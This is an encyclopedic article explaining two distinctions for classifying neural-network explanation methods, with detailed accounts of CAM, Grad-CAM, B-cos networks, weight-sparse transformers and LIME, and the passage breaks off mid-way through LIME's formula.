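# Explicit and non-explicit, interventionist and non-interventionist: two distinctions for classifying neural network explanation methods

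## What the two distinctions mean

An explanation method takes a trained neural network, an input and the network's output, and returns an account of why the network gave that output. For networks that classify pictures, the account is usually a heat map showing the method's estimate of how much each region contributed to the output. A doctor might use one to judge a diagnosis that a network proposes, and a geologist might use one to judge a network's reading of a seismic image. Researchers have proposed many explanation methods, which work in very different ways.

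An explanation method is explicit if it needs a changed architecture, an approximate model of the network, or extra information, and non-explicit if it works with the trained network as it is. A method is interventionist if it must alter the input, and non-interventionist if it explains the output from the unaltered input. The two distinctions can combine in any way, which makes four categories.

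Ghassan AlRegib and Mohit Prabhushankar, two engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced both distinctions in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022). They widened the definition of "explicit" in *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024).

### A classifier and its parts

*Inferential Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2025), a conference tutorial, introduces the basic terms using a network that classifies pictures as dog, cat, horse or bird. The network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neurons form layers. The input layer holds the pixel values, the output layer holds one number for each class, and any layers between them are hidden layers. A unit's activation is its value for a given picture. Researchers designed most of the methods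 below for convolutional networks, in which small sets of weights slide across the whole picture. Each set produces a map of activations that keeps the picture's layout, so a strong activation in the upper left of the map corresponds to something in the upper left of the picture.

The trained network f takes a picture x and outputs ŷ = f(x), a list of logits, one for each of the N classes. A logit is the raw score the network gives a class before the scores are converted to probabilities. The prediction P is the class with the largest logit, P = arg max ŷ. In the tutorial's example, the two highest probabilities are 89% and 9% for an ordinary picture, and 53% and 39% for a noisy one.

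Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, which are its weights and biases. A loss J(P, y) measures how far the prediction P is from the true label y, and each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss: θ′ = θ − ∂J/∂θ. (In practice, the gradient is multiplied by a small step size, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar leave out.) A gradient is the rate at which an output changes with a small change in some other quantity. The training algorithm computes it by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back layer by layer. Backpropagation can also compute ∂J/∂A_L and ∂J/∂x, which give the change in the loss for a small change in one activation A of layer L or one pixel of the input x. Many explanation methods compute such gradients after training, without updating any parameters, and most of those start from the logit of the predicted class instead of the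 loss.

In one sense, every output of a neural network already has a full explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that anyone with the network can write down a trace of f(x), every step of the computation, and that this trace is a formal proof that the network gives y for x. But the trace is nearly useless to a reader because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar call it impractical to parse them all. They contrast networks with decision trees, whose branches test features that a person can name. A network learns its own features and the interactions between them during training, and these features are hard to separate cleanly. An explanation method therefore has to leave out almost all of the computation.

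The methods here are post hoc, meaning they explain a trained network's decision after the network has made it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) attributes the dominance of post hoc methods in the literature to accuracy, since opaque models often outperform readable ones. In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib write a post hoc explanation as M_m(f, x, P), where m is the method, f the network, x the input and P the prediction. The explanation depends on all four. When they added noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat, one network (VGG-16) predicted "coral reef" and another (a Swin Transformer) predicted "Border terrier", so the prediction to be explained differed even with the same method and the same noisy photograph. In this notation, an explicit method changes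 f or adds something to it, and an interventionist method replaces x with other inputs.

Methods also differ in the access they require. A white-box method needs the network's parameters, activations or gradients, while a black-box method needs only its outputs. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) likewise defines black-box methods as those that work only through the model's interface. Many authors also call the network itself a black box, meaning that nobody can easily read it, so a white-box method can explain a black box in that sense.

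Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the network actually computes. A faithful explanation may look wrong to an expert. AlRegib and Prabhushankar give the example of a scan from a patient with COVID-19. Two methods, Grad-CAM and Causal-CAM, each produced a heat map that missed the region showing the disease. When they masked the scan with each heat map and ran the masked versions through the network, it still classified both correctly. They concluded that the network had learned to reach the right answer from the wrong features. If they are right, the heat maps described the network fairly well even though they missed the disease. However, a masked scan is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs the network was trained on, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to what it did with the original.

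### The definitions of 2022 and 2024

In their 2022 article in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar define explicit methods as those that "require an architectural change to the network or a separate network to generate explanations". They call the rest implicit. They define an interventionist method as one that "requires changes in data".

The definition of "explicit" fits some methods exactly. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) illustrate it with the deconvolution network, or DeconvNet, in the second lecture of their short course, *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*. The researcher attaches a second network that runs the layers of the first in reverse and maps activations back to pixel space. The method can't produce an explanation without this second network. Class activation mapping (CAM), which requires a particular arrangement of the network's final layers,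 also fits the definition.

LIME and TCAV do not fit the 2022 article's wording for explicit methods, although the article lists both as explicit. LIME makes altered copies of an input, records the network's outputs for them and fits a simple linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate, meaning a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, and the user reads it as the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) puts such surrogates in their own class, separate from methods that score input features. LIME does not change the network, and a linear formula with a handful of weights is hardly "a separate network". TCAV also leaves the network unchanged. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV trains a small classifier to distinguish the network's activations for those images from its activations for others. It then measures how sensitive a prediction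 is to the concept. One could keep the 2022 wording by counting any linear classifier as a single-layer network, but then almost any procedure that fits weights would be explicit.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib's 2024 restatement removes the difficulty. In their wording, an explicit method changes the architecture (they cite CAM), uses an approximation of the architecture (LIME), or requires additional information (TCAV). They replace "implicit" with "non-explicit", which suits the category because its methods share only the absence of these features. The definition of "interventionist" hardly changes. Such methods "require changes within data", and the example is now RISE, which randomly masks the input many times.

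The definitions remain somewhat loose. LIME approximates how the network behaves near one input, and its linear model has none of the network's architecture. The DeconvNet fits the new wording only if attaching a second network counts as changing the first, as it does in the 2023 lecture. "Additional information" has no stated limit either. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input, needs someone to choose the baseline, often a plain black image. Contrast-CAM needs someone to name a contrast class, the class Q in the question "Why P, rather than Q?". Few people would call a black image or a class name additional information in the way that a folder of striped photographs is. The phrase is most workable if it means data that neither the input nor the network supplies. Contrast-CAM is then non-explicit, since Q is a class the network already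 has.

The word "require" matters in both definitions. Researchers often test a heat map by masking the input and checking whether the prediction stays the same, as with the COVID-19 scan. This test is interventionist. Grad-CAM remains non-interventionist however users check its heat map, because it needs only the original picture to produce one.

### Seventeen methods in four categories

The 2022 article includes a table of 17 methods, with ticks for each design choice. The two distinctions alone divide the methods as follows.

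| | Non-interventionist | Interventionist |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-explicit** | Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Causal-CAM, Counterfactual-CAM, Contrast-CAM, Contrastive Reasoning (7) | SmoothGrad, RISE, Goyal and colleagues' counterfactual visual explanations (3) |
| **Explicit** | Deconvolution, Inverted Representations, CAM, Graph-CNN, TCAV (5) | LIME, CEM (2) |

All seven methods that are both non-explicit and non-interventionist use gradients. Guided Backpropagation backpropagates the gradient of the predicted class's logit to the pixels, dropping negative values along the way. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where it weights the activation maps by averaged gradients and adds them up. Grad-CAM++ computes those weights with a more elaborate average. Counterfactual-CAM reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight what the network would have relied on if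 the predicted object had been absent. Contrast-CAM backpropagates a loss between P and a contrast class Q. Causal-CAM combines maps of these kinds to separate an object from its surroundings. Contrastive Reasoning trains a small second network to recognise noisy images, using contrastive gradients as features. This second network makes predictions but does not help produce the explanations, which is presumably why the table lists the method as implicit.

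Fewer interventionist methods need nothing beyond the network. SmoothGrad adds noise to the same picture several times and averages the gradients. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies and adds up the masks, each weighted by the output it produced. The method of Goyal and colleagues replaces part of the picture with part of another to find which replacement would change the decision.

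The explicit methods that leave the input unchanged include DeconvNet, CAM and TCAV, all mentioned above, as well as Inverted Representations and Graph-CNN. Inverted Representations reconstructs a picture from the activations at some layer to show what information that layer has kept. Graph-CNN turns the patterns inside a convolutional network into a graph that a person can inspect. AlRegib and Prabhushankar don't name either of these two methods when they introduce explicit methods in their text, and they give no reason for putting them in this group. The two methods that are both explicit and interventionist are LIME and CEM. CEM looks for features whose absence from the picture matters to the prediction.

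The two distinctions appear to be separate. Seven of the ten non-explicit methods and five of the seven explicit ones leave the input unaltered, so knowing how a method is classified under one distinction gives hardly any hint of how it is classified under the other. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only 17 methods, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar selected themselves. Three of the methods (Causal-CAM, Contrast-CAM and Contrastive Reasoning) come from their own group, and all three are in the largest category, which would shrink from seven methods to four without them.

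The article also classifies methods as white-box or black-box and as gradient-based or not. These two design choices are less independent of the distinction between interventionist and non-interventionist methods. Only LIME and RISE are black-box, and both alter the input, as expected, because someone who can see only outputs can do little except try different inputs. Of the ten methods the table marks as gradient-based, all but SmoothGrad are non-interventionist. That exception may be why Prabhushankar and AlRegib wrote in 2024 that gradient-based methods are "generally" non-explicit and non-interventionist. The 2022 table marks TCAV as gradient-based, but *VOICE* lists it among the methods that are not.

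Other researchers classify explanation methods differently. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with backpropagation methods and LIME with methods that perturb the input, while *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats SmoothGrad's noise as one of several ways to smooth a gradient. The more usual criteria, listed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), are scope, dependence on the model, type of explanation and timing. AlRegib and Prabhushankar themselves found the design categories ineffective for predicting how the field has developed over time, and prefer to sort methods by the question each one answers.

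### Altering an input and intervening on a cause

"Intervention" has an older and stricter meaning in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formal theory of causes. There, ℙ(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x, while the ordinary conditional probability, ℙ(Y | X = x), is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to be x. The two differ when something else influences both X and Y. For example, dogs often appear on grass in photographs, so a picture with grass in it is more likely to contain a dog, but painting grass into a picture does not add a dog. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023), which follows Pearl, associates interventional explanations with the question "What if I do?" and counterfactual explanations with "What if I had done?".

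AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe this causal sense but don't commit to it. They argue that the possible interventions on an image are too many and too complex to carry out in full. Even after an intervention, it is hard to know whether the effect came from the intended change or from another change that accompanied it. They also don't present the features in a heat map as causes. In their main example, a network classifies a bird as a spoonbill, and the heat map marks its head and its round, pink body. Flamingos share that shape and colour, so the marked regions are correlated with the prediction but are not what makes the bird a spoonbill.

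In the ninth lecture of *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) describe a causal test that would hold one feature fixed, change all the others, then reverse the changes and note the effect. They see three obstacles: no defined set of pixels counts as the same feature from one image to the next, nobody can intervene on all the pixels, and a neural network is not a structural causal model. A structural causal model is a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes.

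The last of these is debatable. Every unit in a network computes a fixed function of units in earlier layers, which is the form a structural causal model takes. But a network has no ready-made correspondence between its variables and things like beaks and legs, which is the same obstacle as with pixels.

The lecture also describes an attempt by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt to get closer to a causal test. They built a function that makes the smallest change to an image that will lead a person to misclassify it, tried it on handwritten digits and showed the results to people online. Selecting interventions this way reduces the number needed.

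An interventionist method changes a network's input and measures how the output changes. The 2025 tutorial gives the example of a picture that a network classifies as an elephant with probability 0.95. The tester covers part of the picture with a grey patch, runs the network again and records how much the probability changes. The comparison between the original output, f(x), and the new output, f(x′), is exact, and it establishes that this change to the pixels produced this change in the output. It doesn't establish whether the output changed because part of the elephant was hidden or because a grey patch was added.

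The same authors also use "intervention" in other senses, which can mislead readers. In the 2022 article, they describe Counterfactual-CAM as intervening on features and Contrast-CAM as intervening on the label, and they write the latter with the do operator. Both methods use gradients and do not change the image, so the table correctly lists them as non-interventionist. In a tutorial, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) discuss a separate idea, "intervenability", which is how open a network's decisions are to intervention by people.

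### The claimed trade-offs

The second lecture of the 2023 course gives a drawback for each category. Some drawbacks concern the other design choices; for example, the lecture says that black-box methods require a lot of computation and gradient-based methods are sensitive to noise. Three directly concern the two distinctions, but the lecture states each in one line without evidence, so they are best read as claims to be tested.

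One claim about explicit methods is that their architectural changes may alter the network's original decisions or its confidence in them. This would be a serious problem, because the heat map would then describe a different network from the one the user wanted to understand. The concern applies to CAM but not to LIME or TCAV, and it does not obviously apply to DeconvNet, which adds a second network and leaves the first unchanged. The risk with LIME is that its surrogate imitates the network badly, and the risk with TCAV is that its example images represent the concept badly. The 2024 definition broadened "explicit" to include approximation and extra information, so the category now includes methods to which the warning does not apply.

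Another claim is that implicit methods are only post hoc and "cannot be used to bootstrap the network", which seems to mean that they cannot help improve it. But in the 2022 article, AlRegib and Prabhushankar credit Contrastive Reasoning, which their own table lists as implicit, with a 4% gain in robustness on a set of noisy images (CIFAR-10C) and a 5.2% gain in accuracy on pictures from sources unlike the training data (the Office dataset). The claim might still hold if it concerns only the finished heat map and not the gradients behind it. LIME and TCAV are also applied to networks that have already been trained, so being post hoc does not distinguish implicit methods from others.

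The remaining claim, that interventions may not be possible on some data, such as biomedical images, is too strong if it refers to altering pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, covers methods that learn which parts of an image to mask, including a variant fast enough to run in real time, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar masked a medical scan themselves in the COVID-19 case. The claim is more plausible in the causal sense. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's 2022 article makes a similar point about seismic images from the Netherlands F3 block, where a network had to recognise faults, salt domes and other structures. Nobody can remove a fault from the rock and repeat the survey, just as nobody can remove a tumour from a patient to see what the scan would have looked like without it. Covering the fault with a grey patch is easy, but the resulting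 image does not look like a survey of unbroken rock.

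## CAM and Grad-CAM: with and without a change of architecture

Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM both make a heat map by adding up the activation maps (feature maps) of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. CAM is explicit because most networks of its time had to be rebuilt and retrained before it would work on them, while Grad-CAM needs no such change. Neither method alters the input, so comparing them isolates the drawbacks of an architectural change fairly well.

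### How CAM works

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM. The method builds on the finding that convolutional layers learn to locate objects even when the training labels give only the class name. Fully connected layers lose this location information because each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so its output no longer corresponds to any place in the image. AlexNet and VGG, two standard networks of the time, end in several fully connected layers.

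CAM works as follows:

1. Remove the fully connected layers at the end of the network and, in some networks, the last few convolutional layers as well.
2. Add a convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, then global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average.
3. Connect the 1,024 averages to the classes through a single linear layer.
4. Retrain the network. Zhou and colleagues used 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
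5. For a new picture, multiply each feature map by its weight for the class of interest and add up the results.

Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, and let Z be the number of cells in the map. Pooling gives F_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j). The logit for class c is S_c = Σ_k w_k F_k, where w_k is the weight that connects map k to class c. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it made little difference.) Changing the order of the sums gives

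S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j).

M_c is the class activation map. The logit is exactly the average of its values, so the map divides the whole logit among the cells of the grid. Finally, CAM enlarges the map, typically 14 by 14 cells, to the size of the picture. This step is less exact because each activation depends on a patch of the picture larger than its own cell.

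The map differs by class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat part below.

### What the change cost

Zhou and colleagues measured how often each network misclassified ImageNet pictures before and after the change. The first number in each cell of the table is the top-1 error, the percentage of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. The second is the top-5 error, the percentage for which the right class is not among the five highest-scoring.

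| Network | Original | Rebuilt for CAM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2 / 11.4 | 33.4 / 12.2 | 2.2 / 0.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 / 11.3 | 35.0 / 13.2 | 3.1 / 1.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 / 19.5 | 51.1 / 26.3 | 8.5 / 6.8 |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers added | 42.6 / 19.5 | 44.9 / 20.9 | 2.3 / 1.4 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 1–2% in most cases, which is about right for top-5 error but too low for top-1 error. AlexNet lost the most accuracy, and adding two convolutional layers recovered most of it.

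GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling and one linear layer, so CAM could run on it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues still removed some of its later layers to get a sharper heat map, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. This raised the network's classification error by 3.1 points but lowered its top-5 localisation error, explained below, from 49.34% to 43.00%. The extra classification error therefore came from the choice of a finer grid, not from a requirement of CAM. Many later convolutional networks, including the ResNet family, end in the same two layers, so CAM needs no architectural change on them either. Whether CAM is explicit therefore depends on the network as well as the method.

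Error rates also understate how much the network has changed. If the top-1 error rises by 2.2 points, the prediction must have changed for at least 2.2% of the pictures, but the share could be much higher, since retraining can correct some mistakes and introduce others. The warning about explicit methods applies to all of those pictures, because CAM explains a prediction that the original network did not make.

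### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced CAM's learned class weights with gradients, which anyone can compute for a trained network. The user chooses a class and runs the picture through the network once. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the class's logit y_c with respect to every activation in the last convolutional layer. The weight for feature map k is the average of its gradients:

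α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j).

The heat map is L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU because negative cells probably belong to objects of other classes. Leaving it out raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98% in their tests. Using the largest gradient in each map instead of the average barely changed the error, which was 59.96%.

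Grad-CAM can explain any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the activations, such as the logit of a class or the probability of a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, asking what colour a fire hydrant in a photograph was. The heat map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap. CAM cannot explain such a network because it needs the feature maps to lead directly to the class scores through pooling and one linear layer.

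Grad-CAM also helped Selvaraju and colleagues find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The heat maps marked faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, which came from an image search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures in each class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a gender-balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The retraining repaired the network and was not part of the explanation, so Grad-CAM remains non-explicit here.

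### Why the two methods agree on some networks

On a network of the type CAM requires, Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant. Suppose that one activation A_k(i, j) rises by a small amount ε. The average F_k then rises by ε/Z and the logit rises by w_k ε/Z. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z in every cell of map k, and the average of Z equal numbers is the same number:

α_k = w_k/Z.

Every feature map has the same number of cells, so Z scales the whole heat map without changing its pattern. It disappears when a program rescales the map for display. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum without the factor 1/Z. With that convention, α_k = w_k exactly.)

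For example, if two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells have averages 2 and 1, and their class weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2, the logit is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. Grad-CAM's weights are 3/4 and −2/4.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | CAM | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −8 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

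Before ReLU, each Grad-CAM value is a quarter of the CAM value, and the four Grad-CAM values add up to the logit, 4. ReLU removes the evidence against the class, so the values in the finished heat map add up to 6 and are no longer an exact breakdown of the logit.

In a network with fully connected layers, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging can then hide a feature map that matters. Suppose the logit is three times the top left cell of A₁ minus three times its bottom right cell. With the values above, the logit is 12 − 6 = 6, all of it from A₁. But the gradients in the four cells are 3, 0, 0 and −3, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives A₁ a weight of zero. This case is extreme, but it shows the trade-off in using Grad-CAM on unmodified networks. Its map is an approximation whose quality depends on the layers above, whereas CAM's map accounts for the whole logit by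 construction.

In a 2019 version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same two localisation errors, 60.09% and 49.34%, for both CAM and Grad-CAM on the unmodified GoogLeNet, as the derivation predicts. This may not be an independent check, because Zhou and colleagues had already published the same figures for CAM, although the two papers describe different cut-offs for turning a heat map into a box.

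### Localisation and faithfulness

Both papers test their heat maps by using them to locate objects. The program keeps the cells above 20% of the map's highest value for CAM, or 15% for Grad-CAM, and draws a box around the largest connected region. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. The networks were trained without any boxes.

CAM's best result came from the rebuilt GoogLeNet, which had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set. This result depended on a hand-made rule for proposing several bounding boxes from each image, without which the error was 42.9%. When trained with bounding boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet had an error of 26.7%.

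Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on VGG-16, using ImageNet's validation set. They also included a simpler method that uses the gradient at each pixel.

| Method | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original network | 30.38 | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| CAM, rebuilt network | 33.40 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Pixel gradients, original network | 30.38 | 61.12 | 51.46 |

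Grad-CAM did slightly better on top-1 error and CAM on top-5 error. (The original network's classification error is lower here than in the CAM paper, so rebuilding the network appears to add 3.0 points of error instead of 2.2.) Since a wrong class counts as a localisation error, Grad-CAM also benefits from running on the better classifier. Dividing the correct localisations by the correct classifications adjusts for this. Grad-CAM located the object in about 62% of the pictures its network classified correctly, and CAM in about 64%. The gap is small and the cut-offs differed, so the two methods located objects about equally well, but Grad-CAM had the advantage of not changing the classifier.

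Grad-CAM did better in another comparison. Other researchers had used CAM's heat maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM's maps from an ordinary VGG-16 instead, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines rose from 44.6% to 49.6%.

A good localisation score does not show that a heat map is faithful, because a network may rely on the background. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also covered patches of 2,510 pictures, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared these changes with each heat map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 is perfect agreement in order and 0 is none. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than CAM. The difference supports this conclusion, but both correlations are low, and covering patches makes pictures off-distribution, so the score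 changes are a doubtful reference.

In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, and the network then classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. The researchers see this as robustness, but it could also mean that a Grad-CAM map shows where the features of a class are even when those features have almost no influence on the prediction. In the 2019 version of the paper, the map for "airliner" seems to mark the background, which gives a user little idea of why the network went wrong.

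### The human studies

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation. The Grad-CAM map is coarse but separates the classes, and Guided Backpropagation adds fine detail, such as a cat's stripes. On its own, Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same image for different classes.

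The first study tested whether people could tell which class an explanation was for. The researchers chose photographs containing objects of exactly two classes and used four methods to make explanations for 90 combinations of photograph and class. They asked 43 workers which of the two classes each explanation depicted, and collected nine answers per explanation. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to the deconvolution method raised its score from 53.33% to 60.37%, according to the 2019 version. These are clear improvements, but workers were still wrong almost four times in ten with the best method, and guessing would have scored 50% if they had to choose one of the two classes.

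In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, but the researchers used only pictures that both had classified correctly, so workers could not judge by the predictions. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Workers could therefore pick the better network from either kind of explanation, somewhat more confidently with Guided Grad-CAM. However, they may simply have preferred the look of VGG-16's images, which is hard to rule out with only one pair of networks.

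Neither study tested Grad-CAM's heat map by itself, and neither included CAM. The studies support the claim that Grad-CAM adds something useful to older non-explicit methods but provide no evidence about explicit methods.

### Is CAM gradient-based?

CAM computes no gradients when it makes a heat map, although the table of 17 methods in the 2022 article marks it as gradient-based. It takes its weights from the final layer. Training used gradients to set those weights, but every method that explains a trained network relies on weights set this way.

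AlRegib and Prabhushankar give no reason for the mark, and they don't list CAM among the examples in their paragraph on gradient-based methods. They may have had the derivation above in mind, since w_k is the gradient of the logit with respect to the pooled value F_k. But by their definition, a gradient-based method uses gradients as features, and CAM doesn't need to compute any. The mark is probably a mistake or a loose way of grouping CAM with the later methods based on it.

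Removing it makes the pattern in the table tidier, since CAM and TCAV are the only explicit methods among those marked as gradient-based.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

The results above come from convolutional networks about a decade old. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In each layer, attention updates each patch's numbers using information from the other patches. A user can arrange the patch values in a grid and apply Grad-CAM's formula to them, so the method still needs no change to the network.

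However, two of Grad-CAM's assumptions are weaker for vision transformers. In a convolutional network, an activation in the upper left depends mainly on the upper left of the picture. After several layers of attention, the values for the upper left patch may depend on any part of the picture, so a high value there is less informative about location. The choice of layer also matters more. Some vision transformers compute the class scores from a class token, an extra item that gathers information from the patches. The patch values from the last layer then have no effect on the logit, so their gradients are zero and the heat map is blank. The user has to choose an earlier point in the network. The link with CAM holds only for transformers that average the patch values and pass the averages through one linear layer. The localisation and faithfulness figures for VGG-16 therefore do not indicate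 how well Grad-CAM explains a vision transformer.

### Changing the architecture on purpose

CAM reduced accuracy, a side effect that researchers wanted to avoid. Other researchers change the network deliberately because they think a network designed for explanation can give better explanations than any method applied to an ordinary network.

*B-cos Networks* (2022) takes this approach with image classifiers. A unit in an ordinary linear layer computes w·x = |w| |x| cos φ, where φ is the angle between its weights w and its input x. A B-cos unit fixes |w| at 1 and multiplies the result by |cos φ|^(B−1), where B is a number greater than 1. With B = 2 and cos φ = 0.5, the extra factor halves the output. A unit can therefore respond strongly only when its input closely matches its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the pictures.

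For a given image x, each unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the layers combine into a single matrix W(x) such that f(x) = W(x)x. The matrix row for a class gives each pixel's contribution to that class's score. The explanation is exact, as with CAM, but it covers the whole network instead of only the last layers.

The B-cos version of VGG-11 was more accurate than the ordinary one, and the other networks lost only a little accuracy, 1.1 percentage points in one case. In *B-cos Networks*, W(x) explained the B-cos networks at least as well as any of the post hoc methods tested explained the ordinary ones. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet with longer training and more varied training pictures. The VGG that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt reached only 66.6%, but most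 of that gap probably reflects eight years of progress in designing and training networks.

Retraining from scratch may not be necessary either. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert networks that are already trained. They applied this to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using limited data and computing power. The converted model was competitive with the original at recognising classes it had received no specific training for. Conversion reduces the data and computing power that the explicit approach needs, but the explanation still describes the converted network and not the original.

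Changing language models to make them easier to interpret has so far had much larger drawbacks than the change CAM requires. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others and a person can trace the connections.

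They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models equally good at predicting code. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that kind to the end of the text.

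The team also used its understanding of a circuit to predict a mistake. One model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The team reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on them too, which suggests that studying a readable model can sometimes reveal weaknesses in ordinary ones.

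Gao and colleagues call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. A larger model can improve on both, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

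Gao and colleagues also report early work on explaining ordinary models. They train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's, so that the sparse model can stand in for the original. This leaves the original model unchanged, but the explanation, like LIME's, is limited by how well the simpler model imitates the original.

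## LIME: a simple model fitted to altered inputs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is explicit and interventionist because it builds an approximate model of the network from the network's outputs for altered inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, not only neural networks.

Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, meaning that the simple model should behave like the network on inputs close to the input being explained. They accept that no simple model can imitate a large network on every input.

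### How LIME works

One of their examples is a photograph that a network called Inception classified as an electric guitar with probability 0.32, an acoustic guitar with 0.24 and a Labrador with 0.21. LIME explains each class separately:

1. Divide the input into regions. In a picture these are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In a text they are words.
2. Make many altered copies by switching regions off at random. In a picture, a region that is off turns grey or takes on its own average colour. In a text, the word disappears.
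3. Run the network on each copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which regions were on, using only a few regions.

The guitar in the photograph was acoustic, and LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard had misled the network.

The explanation ξ(x) is the simple model that minimises a weighted loss plus a complexity penalty:

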